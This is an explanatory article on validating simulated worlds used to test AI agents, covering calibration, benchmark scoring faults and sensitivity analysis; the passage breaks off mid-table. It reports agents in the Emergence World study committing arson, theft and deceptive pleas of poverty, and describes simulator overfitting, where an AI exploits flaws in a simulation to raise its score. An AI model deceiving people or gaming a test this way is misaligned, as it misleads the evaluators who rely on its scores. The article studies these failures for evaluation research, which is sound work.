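# Validating the simulated worlds used to test AI systems

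## What a simulated test world is and what validating it means

A simulated test world is a software environment with its own rules and state, often including simulated people, in which an AI system acts and receives a score. Developers have built simulated online shops, airline booking desks, emergency departments, smart homes and workspaces for robot arms. Each one represents some part of reality, which modellers call the target system. A score matters because people use it to draw conclusions about the target system, for example that an AI agent is ready to handle refunds or that one robot controller is better than another. That claim or decision is the intended use of the result.

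Validation means checking whether a simulated world represents its target system well enough for the intended use. Some difference between simulation and reality always remains, which roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. For a test's conclusion to hold, the gap must be small enough in the respects that affect that conclusion. Engineers faced this problem long before AI. They have run simulations since digital computers became available in the 1950s, and most of the vocabulary of validation comes from their work.

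### Why developers build simulated worlds, and from what parts

The most obvious reason to test an AI system in a simulated world is cost. According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), tests on real robots are expensive and slow, wear out the hardware, and must stay within safety limits, while a simulator supplies controlled observations cheaply and in large numbers. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) notes that real human interaction at the scale of an evaluation also takes time and money. Many tests of customer-service agents therefore use a user simulator, which is a language model that plays the customer, patient or client.

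Another reason to test in simulation is to avoid harm. An AI agent with access to business software can do things that nobody can undo; *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) gives payments and software deployments as examples. In a simulated company, the money is imaginary. A simulation can also restart from the same state with the same random draws, so that two AI systems face identical customers. Company records hold only the decisions people made and what followed, but a simulation can run the alternatives too. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a simulated e-commerce company, saves the state of the market and replays it under different decisions, which allows a direct comparison between a price cut and no price cut in the same week.

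Such a world has rules, parameters and a state. The rules determine the result of each action, for example that sales stop when stock reaches zero. The parameters are the numbers inside the rules, such as how many shoppers arrive each day or how much a late delivery annoys them. Designers often hide the parameters from the AI system, which then has to infer them from results, as a real firm would. The state is everything the software carries from one step to the next, such as prices, stock and cash.

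Many worlds also contain simulated people. An agent-based model simulates many individual actors that follow their own rules and interact. Researchers call the model generative when language models control the actors. Interaction can produce emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that are not written into any actor's rules, such as a price war between sellers who each follow a simple pricing rule.

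Outsiders overlook scoring, but bad scoring alone can ruin a test. Caban cites a review of agent benchmarks which found that agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks, so a high score on those tasks may not reflect competence.

In some recent simulated worlds, a language model also produces the environment's responses, and it makes errors that ordinary code rarely makes. *OccuBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that works this way, documents simulators that invented rooms, dropped people from a roster and enforced constraints that were not in the specification. In each case, the agent under test had chosen a correct strategy and failed because of the simulator.

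### Verification, calibration and validation in one shop

Three kinds of check are easy to confuse, and an invented example separates them. Suppose an online shop sells a single product, a phone charger that costs it $10, and the owner wants an AI system to set the price. The designers of a simulated shop write one demand rule:

daily sales = A × (price / 20)^(−e)

Here A is the number of chargers sold per day at $20, and e measures how fast sales fall when the price goes up.

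Verification means checking that the software does what its designers specified. With A = 40 and e = 2, a price of $10 should give 160 sales. If a programmer has typed the exponent as 1, the program returns 80 and fails verification. Once the programmer corrects the error, the simulated shop passes, but it may still be a poor copy of the real shop, which sells 50 chargers a day at $20 rather than the simulated 40.

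Calibration is setting the parameters so that the output fits chosen real data. The designers use the sales records to set A to 50. But the records contain no information about e, because the shop has charged $20 for two years. At that price the fraction in the rule equals 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. The designers guess 1.5 for e, and average simulated sales match average real sales exactly.

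Validation concerns the use, and the use is to choose a price. Under this rule, profit peaks at a price of 10 × e / (e − 1), which is $30 when e is 1.5. The AI system finds that price. Suppose, though, that real buyers are more sensitive than the designers guessed, and that e is really 3:

| Daily profit at a price of | $15 | $20 | $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shop (e = 1.5) | $385 | $500 | $544 |
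| Real shop (e = 3) | $593 | $500 | $296 |

The simulated shop has passed verification and calibration, but following its results would move the price in the wrong direction. Testing it on a held-back half of the sales records would not have exposed the error, because the price was $20 in that half too. The owner needs field evidence, which is data gathered from the target system itself, independently of the simulation. The owner could start by selling at $18 and $22 for a few weeks.

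The same software may be adequate for a different use. If the owner wants to know how many parcels the warehouse will pack next month at an unchanged price, e is irrelevant. It therefore makes little sense to call a simulated world valid without saying what use it is valid for.

### Where the framework comes from

Naylor and Finger (1967), *Verification of Computer Simulation Models*, is an early and much-cited treatment of how to validate simulations of industrial systems. Its title uses "verification" for what researchers now call validation, which shows how unsettled the terms were. According to Sargent and Balci (2017), in *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, Fishman and Kiviat made perhaps the first clear statement of the modern distinction between verification and validation in 1968.

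Naylor and Finger combined three positions from the philosophy of science into a three-stage procedure. Rationalism requires that a model follow logically from clearly stated assumptions. Empiricism requires evidence for every assumption and outcome. Positive economics requires only correct outcomes, whatever the assumptions behind them. In their procedure, the modeller first builds the model from theory, observation and general knowledge, then tests its assumptions against data where possible, and finally compares its input–output behaviour with that of the real system. The second stage guards against a model that gets the right answer by luck. In the shop, it would have required some evidence for e before anyone looked at profits.

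The standard modern framework is that of Robert Sargent, a simulation researcher at Syracuse University. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, distinguishes four activities:

- Data validity means ensuring that the data for building and testing the model are adequate and correct. If the charger was out of stock on some days, those zeros in the sales records do not mean that nobody wanted one.
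- Conceptual model validation examines the theories and assumptions before they become code. The shop's rule leaves out rival sellers, which is harmless only if rivals do not react to its prices.
- Computerised model verification is the check for programming errors described above.
- Operational validation compares output with reality. Its test is whether the output has a "satisfactory range of accuracy for the model's intended purpose" over the conditions in which people will use the model.

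A simulation that passes the last test has operational validity. Sargent wants modellers to set the acceptable range of accuracy before development starts or very early in it, which stops them from later choosing a range that their simulation happens to meet. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines the idea mathematically. The real quantity must lie within some tolerance of the predicted one, and the intended use determines the tolerance. A 10% error in daily sales might be fine for staffing a warehouse but too large for choosing between prices of $19 and $20.

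Someone validating a model can reject a valid one, which Sargent calls the model builder's risk, or accept an invalid one, which he calls the model user's risk. He regards the user's risk as the one to keep small.

Operational validation can catch what the other activities miss. *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub, 2016) describes an example from the 1970s, when Sargent and his doctoral student Harold Anderson simulated an experimental interactive computer at an IBM research centre. Their graphs of simulated and measured behaviour disagreed because a programming error in the operating system kept the real machine from following its documented scheduling rule. Checking the simulation against the documentation would not have revealed the error, because the simulation had copied the documented rule.

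That comparison depended on measurements of the real machine. Sargent thinks high confidence is usually impossible when nobody can collect such data, and modellers then rely on weaker evidence. One kind is face validity, which means that the simulation looks plausible to people who know the system or, in recent work, to a language model acting as judge. Another is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a result changes when the assumptions change. In the shop, raising e from 1.5 to 3 lowers the best price from $30 to $15, so the recommendation depends heavily on a number nobody measured. Modellers can also check whether the simulation reproduces an empirical regularity, a pattern that recurs in real data. Economists call this a stylised fact. A well-known example is that days of large price swings in financial markets tend to cluster.

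Testers can also compare a simulation with a second one, but the second may share the first's faults. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) replayed smart-home tests on physical devices and found that a second simulator never disagreed with the first on any case they had in common, and that only physical measurement revealed what both simulators missed.

### Four claims that a simulation may have to support

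People mostly draw four kinds of conclusions from simulated tests of AI, and evidence that a simulated world is valid for one kind can be worthless for another.

A ranking, such as system A setting prices better than system B, is often the least demanding result to validate. It can be right despite large errors if they affect all systems alike. If three AI systems earn $600, $500 and $400 in the simulated shop and $300, $250 and $200 in the real one, every simulated figure is double the real one, but the order is right. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes two measures of this kind of agreement in robotics. Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real results follow a straight line, and equals 1 for the three systems here. Mean maximum rank violation penalises a simulator for putting two systems in the wrong order, in proportion to the real gap between them, so swapping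 two systems that perform almost equally well adds little to the penalty.

To measure an absolute success rate, a simulation has to produce rates that match those in reality. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a video-generating model, used in place of real robot trials, that captured how well controllers did relative to one another under unfamiliar conditions but underestimated their absolute success. For the strongest controller, the correlation across types of condition was 0.86. Success rates also depend on how the user is simulated. Caban cites an experiment in which agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the user, and the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that more realistic simulated users substantially lower the apparent performance of assistants. An owner therefore can't use a simulation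 to tell whether an agent resolves 70% or 80% of complaints without running some of the same trials in reality to estimate the simulation's bias.

A claim about a causal mechanism is a claim about why something happens. Suppose sales in both the simulated shop and the real one stay high for a month after a discount ends. In the simulation, this happens because satisfied buyers come back. In reality, they may be telling their friends. This is an example of underdetermination, where several mechanisms produce the same observed pattern, so the pattern can't be used to tell them apart. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) makes this point about agent-based models in general, arguing that they can show a mechanism is sufficient to produce a social pattern but not that it is necessary.

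The fourth claim is about the effect of a policy, a rule that an owner or a regulator imposes. An example is whether a ban on changing prices more than once a day would save shoppers money. The simulation has to correctly predict the difference between the world with the ban and the world without it. Some errors cancel out, so if the simulated shop overstates spending by 10% in both worlds, the percentage saving is still correct. But an error in how sellers respond to the ban does not cancel out, and past records offer little help if no such ban has ever existed. Larooij and Törnberg therefore require validation evidence to concern the same mechanism or outcome that the model is supposed to inform. A good match on daily sales totals would leave the effect of the ban almost untested.

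### What changes when the simulation tests an AI system

In Sargent's framework, people decide the range of conditions in which they will use a simulation model, then test it under those conditions. He warns that a model may be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, and that passing many tests does not guarantee validity across the whole range. This warning is more serious when an AI system is inside the simulation, because the system's actions determine which conditions arise, and in most tests the system is trying to maximise a score.

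If the shop's designers had guessed e = 0.8, the rule would look harmless around $20. But when e is below 1, sales fall more slowly than the price rises, so profit grows without limit and there is no best price. At $2,000, the simulated shop sells about 1.3 chargers a day and earns roughly $2,500. No human analyst would have tried that price, so the flaw could have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI system that searches over prices will find it quickly.

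Zeng and colleagues use the term simulator overfitting for the general failure, in which an AI system learns regularities that hold in the simulated world but not in reality. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training or search reinforces whatever raises the score, and an error in the simulation can raise it as effectively as a real insight. The $2,000 charger is easy to spot, but other cases are subtler. For example, if a shop's simulated customers have no memory, an AI system could learn to raise and lower prices every few hours, which real customers might come to resent.

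Picking the strategy that scores best in a simulation produces a similar distortion, even when the simulation's errors are small and don't favour any strategy in advance. Suppose 1,000 pricing strategies are equally good in reality, and the simulation misjudges the daily profit of each by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $20. A developer who picks the strategy with the highest simulated profit and reports that figure will overstate the shop's real profit by about $65 a day, because the winner is the strategy whose profit was most inflated by error.

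Flaws in a simulated world can also distort the ranking of AI systems. An error shared by all the systems preserves their order only if it affects them equally, and a system that is better at finding flaws gains more from them. It is therefore not enough to check the simulation under ordinary conditions, with typical prices and patient customers. Validators also have to check whether it can be trusted in the states the AI system reached during the test.

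## Inspecting the design and asking whether it looks real

Anyone can start validating a simulated world by reading its rules and looking at what it produces, without any data from the target system. Reading the rules is part of what Sargent calls conceptual model validation, and looking at the output checks face validity. Both take little effort, and a careful reader can finish before a long run, when errors are still easy to fix. Reading the rules can also reveal a missing process. If the designers of a simulated shop forgot about returned goods, comparing simulated and real profits might show a discrepancy, but the designers would still have to find its cause.

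### Reading the rules of Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town in which ten AI agents live together for weeks. They think tests lasting minutes or hours miss what happens when agents run continuously alongside one another, as in fleets of customer-service agents, research assistants and infrastructure management. These deployments are the target system, rather than any human town. A validator can therefore ask whether each of the town's rules has a measurable counterpart in such a deployment.

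The town has more than 40 locations and runs on New York time. Agents receive the city's live weather and news and can access the web. They act through more than 120 tools, which are functions such as sending a message or writing a blog post. Many tools work only in one place, such as the town hall. Agents can propose new rules, which pass with 70% approval. Each agent's energy decays constantly, and the agent dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements to peers who vote on grants.

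| Design choice | Possible counterpart in a company's agent fleet | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Live weather and news | Outside information that the agents read | Logs of what deployed agents receive |
| Tools tied to locations | Access permissions | Permission records |
| 70% vote on new rules | None in most companies, where managers set the rules | A fleet that governs itself, if one exists |
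| Decaying energy and death | Limits on computing budgets | How fast real agents use up a budget, and what happens then |
| Theft and arson | Misuse of accounts, damage to shared systems | Incident records |

The live feeds are the easiest item to check, but checking them reveals little about the other rows. A weather station can confirm that it is raining in New York, but the effect of rain on the agents depends on rules that the designers wrote. If the phone charger shop from the previous section subscribed to a live weather service, and its designers assumed that rain doubles sales, the doubling would still be a guess. Akkil and colleagues make the more modest claim that the feeds expose agents to events that no experimenter wrote, as a real deployment would. They also acknowledge that the feeds prevent anyone from cleanly attributing the agents' behaviour to a single feedback loop inside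 the town. Experimenters can switch the feeds off when they need repeatable conditions.

Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, use the term "physics washing" for a related risk in social simulation, where a rigorous environment makes a model of behaviour seem credible even though nobody has properly validated it. For example, a traffic simulator can guarantee that a simulated commuter only takes roads that exist, but this doesn't show that a real commuter would choose the same route.

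The most consequential design choices in Emergence World are in the agents' instructions, which Akkil and colleagues reproduce in an appendix. Each agent has a need for "Influence", and the instructions list ways to replenish it, including writing good blog posts, getting proposals accepted, and asserting dominance by punching or intimidating others. The instructions also define physical violence as criminal, so they reward conduct that they forbid. They tell the Conflict Mediator to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggest physical confrontation as one way to do it. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools deliberately, to create moral dilemmas, and real companies sometimes give staff conflicting incentives. But the amount of violence in the town must partly depend on how strongly the instructions encourage it, which a reader can see without running the simulation.

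Reading also reveals inconsistencies. In the main description, the 70% threshold applies to agents present at the town hall, while the town's constitution requires 70% of all agents. With ten agents alive and five in the hall, a proposal would need four votes under the first rule and seven under the second. One agent started 28 fires according to a table and 56 according to a narrative account of the same run. These may be errors in the write-up rather than in the software, but someone has to resolve them before anyone can reproduce the results.

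### What happened in the five worlds

Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days each. Four copies each used a different language model to control all ten agents, and the fifth used a mix of the four models.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Many, until the population died out within four days | Few proposals |
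| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout the run | Moderate activity with some dissent |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 237, rising quickly and then levelling off | Most active, with narrow approval |

The meaning of these differences depends on the rules. Agents can die only by running out of energy or being voted out. Since nobody voted in the GPT-5-mini world, all ten agents there must have run out of energy. They might have survived the 15 days if energy had decayed more slowly, and nothing about a customer-service fleet determines what the decay rate should be. Akkil and colleagues also labelled this world "dysfunction without governance", but their definition of that label requires an intact population.

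The researchers ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and report one representative run per world. They write that each world's general character was the same across runs, though the figures varied. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and describe their observations as illustrations rather than causal findings. Other limitations they state include starting every world with the same ten roles, using cheaper models rather than each company's best, and counting votes and crimes as imperfect proxies for governance and crime.

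The paper's discussion claims more than these limitations allow. For example, it argues that an agent's safety depends partly on the population around it, and one piece of evidence is that Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when living among themselves but in only 0.4% in the mixed world. Differences in the agents' roles may also explain this gap. The first figure averages over all ten roles, while the mixed world had only three Grok agents: the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. Gemini controlled the Conflict Mediator there. Both the surrounding agents and the mix of roles changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

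### How often researchers stop at plausibility

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how researchers validate generative agent-based models. In March 2025 they searched Scopus, a bibliographic database, which returned 209 papers, and they followed up references from the relevant ones. They kept 35 papers in which several language-model agents interact and the aim is to reproduce human social behaviour. They found five kinds of validation, and some papers used more than one as a main technique:

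| Kind of validation | Papers using it as a main technique |
|---|---|
| Judgement by people or language models | 12 |
| Loose comparison with well-known social patterns | 14 |
| Comparison with human-generated data | 12 |
| Comparison with similar models | 2 |
| Internal consistency, such as sensitivity analysis | 1 |

Fifteen of the 35 papers relied on subjective assessment alone, and 22 used it as their primary method. Subjective assessment here includes arguments that a simulated pattern resembles a known one, as well as ratings by eye. Most of the papers relied on a single simulation run. One person did all the coding, which Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge as a limitation. They also excluded papers mainly about completing tasks, so the proportions may differ for the simulated shops and help desks that developers use to score AI agents.

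Judging a simulation by whether it looks real was a weak test even before language models, and their fluency has made it weaker. Taillandier and colleagues cite a three-party Turing test in which judges had to decide which of two conversation partners was human. The judges chose GPT-4.5 over the actual person 73% of the time. A simulated customer can therefore pass for a real one in conversation while buying, complaining and giving up at unrealistic rates. According to Larooij and Törnberg, researchers who compare simulated and human text statistically often find large differences that readers miss. The simulated messages tend to be longer, more polite and more articulate. Even a perfect match in style would be weak evidence that a simulation can show how a ranking algorithm changes what people share.

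Taillandier and colleagues call the underlying problem the "Fluency Fallacy": evaluators fail to tell valid decisions from invalid ones when a fluent justification accompanies both. They propose measuring it as

FF = 1 − AUC

Here AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid decision gets a higher plausibility rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, counting ties as half. Perfect evaluators would have an FF of 0, and evaluators no better than chance would have 0.5. An FF above 0.5 means that evaluators tend to find invalid decisions more plausible than valid ones. The paper proposes FF but reports no measurements of it. As a safeguard, it also suggests hiding the agents' explanations and showing evaluators only what happened, such as which resources changed hands and who voted for what.

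### Language models as judges of their own output

Some researchers ask a language model to rate how believable a simulation is, because this is quick and cheap. These ratings are least reliable when the same model produced the behaviour. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that customers stay polite after a third failed refund. It will write polite customers and then rate them as realistic, so its error raises the score. Larooij and Törnberg also cite evidence that language models favour their own output and are poorly calibrated as evaluators. Using a different model as the rater removes the most direct circularity, but two models trained on similar text may share the same error.

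Language models sometimes agree with human raters, and this is a common defence of using them as judges. Larooij and Törnberg think the agreement mostly shows how limited untrained human judgement is, since earlier research found that lay raters struggle to tell AI-generated text from human text. Because both judges are unreliable, their agreement gives little reason to trust either.

Emergence World provides an unusual opportunity to check a model's judgement against records, although the task was detecting lies rather than rating believability. Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 logged actions, and it flagged 81 as deception. They then compared the flags with the town's records of credits, votes and actions:

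- The records confirmed 39 flags. Most were agents pleading poverty while they still had credits.
- Eleven concerned false claims that agents had spread as part of declared experiments, which Akkil and colleagues set aside.
- Fourteen were not deception. Some were true reports of theft or arson that the classifier had treated as fabrications.
- Seventeen had no record to check against.

The audit covered only flagged actions, so it can't be used to estimate how many lies the classifier missed. Still, the useful evidence came from the records. A simulated world that keeps a reliable record of its own state gives validators better evidence than a transcript does.

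### Faults in tasks and scoring

Inspection has been most productive for tasks and scoring rules, because these often have a right answer that can be checked. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passed 38% of a set of airline tasks in tau-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, and traces the fault to the scoring. The scorer checks whether the database ends in the correct state and, for some tasks, whether the reply contains certain text. In one task, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that never responds also passes.

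An agent that does nothing scored 6.0% on tau-bench's retail tasks. Repeating the trials doesn't expose this fault, because the agent passes the same tasks every time. A designer could have found it by asking what an agent would score for doing nothing.

Such faults are common. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examines 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reports major issues in 25.7% of them and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues was 13.2% for mathematics, where tasks usually have a numerical answer and need no environment, but 38.4% for professional tasks and 42.2% for safety and alignment. Complicated environments and grading leave more room for unstated assumptions, so tests that use simulated worlds are probably among the more likely to have faults. Automated auditors also make mistakes, so the exact percentages are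 less reliable than the pattern across fields.

Scoring faults can bias results in either direction. The refund task makes agents look better than they are. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark, concludes that the benchmark's faults made agents look worse. On a sample of 50 items, its raters mostly agreed on whether the agent or the benchmark was responsible for each failure, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.851 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the audit looked only at tasks that one agent had failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise examines 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and notes that this design can't reveal undeserved successes. Auditors who read only failures can find faults that understate ability, but they will miss passes like the silent agent's.

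Faults can also change which system ranks highest. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests in which AI systems write database queries. The audit found that correcting the questions and reference answers could change how the methods ranked.

Auditors need a procedure for deciding whether the agent or the benchmark caused a failure. For tau-bench's airline tasks, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes giving two language models the transcript, the airline's policy and the answer key for each failed run. The models could attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably satisfied the customer, and a fault in the specification best explained the failure. Judging against a written policy is easier to defend than rating believability, because a person can check each step. *Who Guards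 the Benchmarks?* (2026) sorts defects by whether they lie in the reference solution, the instructions or the environment, and focuses on finding them before a benchmark is released. Comparing the log with the specification before release could also catch simulator errors like the invented rooms in OccuBench.

Some checks miss errors because they aren't independent of what they check. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* describes errors that the reference answer shares with the replay used to confirm it. If a program miscalculates a baggage fee when it writes the answer key, and the same code later replays the task, the replay will match the key even though the fee is wrong. To catch the error, someone has to work out the fee from the airline's policy without using that code.

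### Why sound parts can make an unrealistic whole

A simulated world can be wrong even when each part is accurate, so the relationships between the parts also need evidence. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, give the example of simulated populations, whose designers often take the distributions of attributes such as age and occupation from official statistics, then draw each attribute separately. Suppose 20% of a town's 1,000 residents are under 16 and 25% of all residents drive to work. Separate draws would produce about 50 children who drive to work, although both percentages are correct. Statistical methods can approximate realistic combinations of attributes, but Li and Tao point out that even a demographically accurate population does not determine people's beliefs and incentives.

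The same thing can happen with processes. A simulated shop might take its delivery times from courier records and its complaint rate from help-desk records. If the software draws the two independently, late parcels don't cause complaints, so an AI system can switch to a cheap, slow courier without receiving more of them.

Li and Tao argue that the order in which agents act, and the information each one sees, can determine a simulation's results even when designers treat them as implementation details. For example, if simulated shoppers always act in the same order and chargers are scarce, the first shoppers get them all. A researcher might then mistakenly attribute their success to their personalities.

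Interaction can also enlarge small errors or hide them. If each round of conversation increases an error by 10%, a 1% error exceeds 100% after 49 rounds. Taillandier and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which agents gradually converge on the language model's default opinion. They propose tracking this with an index:

DHI(t) = 1 − Var(X_t) / Var(X_0)

Here X_t is the agents' position on some question at time t, and Var is the variance across agents. If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75, so three quarters of the initial disagreement has disappeared. People sometimes converge too, so a high value isn't proof of a fault. But unrealistic convergence is easy to miss by eye, because the simulation settles down and every message may sound reasonable.

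Inspectors can look for such problems only if they can see the connections. Li and Tao therefore want designers to specify the rules for timing, visibility, incentives and changes of state as separate, versioned parts of the simulation, with logs, instead of leaving them implicit in the agents' prompts.

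## Sensitivity analysis and what a result depends on

A simulated world usually contains choices that its designers could reasonably have made differently, such as a decay rate or the wording of an instruction. Sensitivity analysis varies these choices and measures the effect on the result. It requires more runs but no data from the target system, and it shows which assumptions most need real measurements.

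### How the method works

An analyst first picks the output that matters for the intended use, such as daily profit, and the inputs that might affect it. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution over a range of plausible values, then draws many random combinations of values, runs the simulation for each one, and calculates how much of the output's variance each input accounts for.

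The usual measures are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. When the inputs are independent, the first-order index of an input Xi is

Si = Var(E[Y | Xi]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the output, and E[Y | Xi] is its average when Xi is fixed and all the other inputs vary. An index of 0.4 means that learning the true value of Xi would reduce the variance of Y by 40% on average. The total index also includes the effects that Xi has in combination with other inputs:

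Ti = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xi)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew every input except Xi.

A small example shows why analysts need both. Suppose that

Y = X1 + 3·X1·X2

and that both inputs are independent and uniform on [−1, 1]. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1/3. The first term contributes 1/3 to the variance of Y, and the second contributes 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1. The two terms are uncorrelated, so Var(Y) = 4/3. The four indices follow:

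- If X1 is fixed, X2 averages to 0 and the average of Y is X1. The variance of X1 is 1/3, so S1 = (1/3) / (4/3) = 0.25.
- If X2 is fixed, the average of Y is 0 whatever value X2 has, so S2 = 0.
- If only X1 is unknown, Y = X1·(1 + 3·X2), which has variance (1 + 3·X2)² / 3. This averages 4/3 over the values of X2, so T1 = 1.
- If only X2 is unknown, the variance of Y is 3·X1², which averages 1. So T2 = 1 / (4/3) = 0.75.

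X2 has a first-order index of zero, yet if it were the only unknown input, three quarters of the variance would remain on average. An analyst who changed one input at a time from the centre, where both inputs are 0, would miss X2's influence, because changing X2 alone leaves Y at 0. But when X1 is 1, moving X2 from −1 to 1 raises Y from −2 to 4.

The phone charger shop has the same problem. At the usual price of $20, changing the buyers' price sensitivity e has no effect on simulated sales. At $30, raising e from 1.5 to 3 cuts sales from about 27 a day to about 15. An analyst has to vary the price and e together to discover that e matters.

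A common way of estimating both indices for k inputs uses N × (k + 2) runs, where N is often 1,000 or more. With N = 1,000, ten inputs need 12,000 runs, which take little computing time for a formula but a lot for a large simulation.

### The CovidSim epidemic model

Imperial College London's CovidSim is an agent-based epidemic model in which people meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. In March 2020 the Imperial team used it to compare measures such as closing schools and isolating suspected cases. The model played an important part in the British government's move from pursuing herd immunity to suppressing the virus.

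CovidSim has 940 parameters, far too many to vary together. In 2021, researchers in the Netherlands, Britain and Poland published a sensitivity analysis of it. They first reduced the number of parameters with advice from the Imperial team, setting aside those that COVID-19 runs did not use, such as many of the vaccination settings. They then tried 60 others in exploratory rounds. The final analysis varied 19 parameters and used 3,000 runs for each of two policy scenarios. They started with a coarse sample, then added runs for the inputs that turned out to matter.

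Three of the 19 inputs explained about half of the variance in cumulative deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. They were the latent period (the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious), which mattered mainly at the start of the epidemic, the delay before case isolation began, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The last two concern how people and authorities respond, which nobody could have measured well in March 2020. The first-order indices of all 19 inputs added up to a little under 80% in one scenario and about 90% in the other, so interactions between inputs accounted for a fairly small part of the variance.

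The analysis also found that CovidSim magnified uncertainty. The standard deviation of an input averaged about 20% of its mean, while that of predicted deaths was 61% of the mean in the scenario with stricter controls and 39% in the other. Relative uncertainty therefore roughly tripled in the first scenario and doubled in the second. For the stricter scenario, the Imperial team had reported a single figure of 8,700 deaths. The average across the new runs was almost twice that, and some unlikely outcomes were five or six times as high. A government that compared a single figure like this with its supply of intensive-care beds could have concluded that it had enough when there was a considerable risk that it did not.

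### Wording, memory and timing as inputs

When language models control the simulated agents, designers also have to choose how to describe each agent, how to present its memories, when it acts, and which model to use. Most of these choices have no natural range to test across. Different phrasings of an instruction, for example, have no natural order, so analysts usually compare a few reasonable alternatives.

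Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, varied the format of the agents' description in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and the other agent gets nothing. The description says each agent is strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. When GPT-5.2 played both agents, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the description written as a plain paragraph, but 23.0% of the time with the same description written as a bulleted list.

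For each feature that Ye and colleagues varied, the table gives the largest resulting change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points. Changes marked "n.s." were not statistically significant.

| Feature varied | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the agent's description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (n.s.) | 8.8 |
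| Format of the agent's memory | 6.2 | 2.7 (n.s.) | 13.8 (n.s.) | 1.0 (n.s.) |

A designer who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that formatting hardly matters. Testing an agent only against opponents that follow fixed rules, such as always defecting, can also mislead. Against such opponents, the switch from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, it changed by 75 points. One likely reason is that when one agent defects, the other has a reason to defect too. Interaction between agents also increased the effect for Claude and Gemini, but reduced it by about 9 points for DeepSeek.

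If a result changes when the same motives are written as bullet points instead of paragraphs, that is a clear sign of a problem, because real people's motives have no such formatting. Other settings do have real counterparts, so a result that depends on them may tell us something about the world. For example, if the number of posts in a simulated news feed changes how people cluster by opinion, the same may be true of real feeds. Ye and colleagues therefore distinguish changes to how a simulation is presented to the language model from changes to what is simulated.

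Li and Tao argue that turn order can determine a result, but there is less evidence about its effect. Ye and colleagues varied a related setting, the probability that an agent acts in a given round, in a simulated social network of 100 agents. This significantly changed both of their measures of clustering by opinion with all four model families. The size of the news feed had smaller effects, which were significant for only some models. Designers can test the effect of turn order by shuffling it and rerunning the simulation.

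Wording can affect conclusions in other kinds of test too. In *Bias Cascade*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) had language models act out 30 classic social experiments. They scored each model by the share of results that went in the same direction as the human study, minus the share that went in the opposite direction. The best model scored 0.453. Paraphrasing one shared instruction produced scores from 0.220 to 0.593, while doubling the number of agents made no significant difference. Rankings can be as sensitive to wording as absolute scores. *MEMO* (2026) reports a round-robin poker tournament between six language models under five nearly equivalent prompts, in which pairs of models frequently swapped places.

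Some changes to a prompt's wording have no discernible effect. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) describes an epidemic simulation in which replacing "knows about" with "is aware of" did not noticeably change how much the agents moved. The paper treats this as a reason for more confidence in the simulation, but one pair of synonyms is a very small sample of the wordings a designer might have used. The paper also warns that analyzing prompts thoroughly can become prohibitively expensive.

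### Changing the language model

Swapping the language model behind a simulated world is a simple test, and it can change scores enormously. Changing the model that plays the customer moves scores on tau-bench, for example. OccuBench provides a more extreme case, because a language model there generates the whole environment. *OccuBench* reports scores for eight agents under three different simulators:

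| Model acting as simulator | Average success rate of the eight agents |
|---|---|
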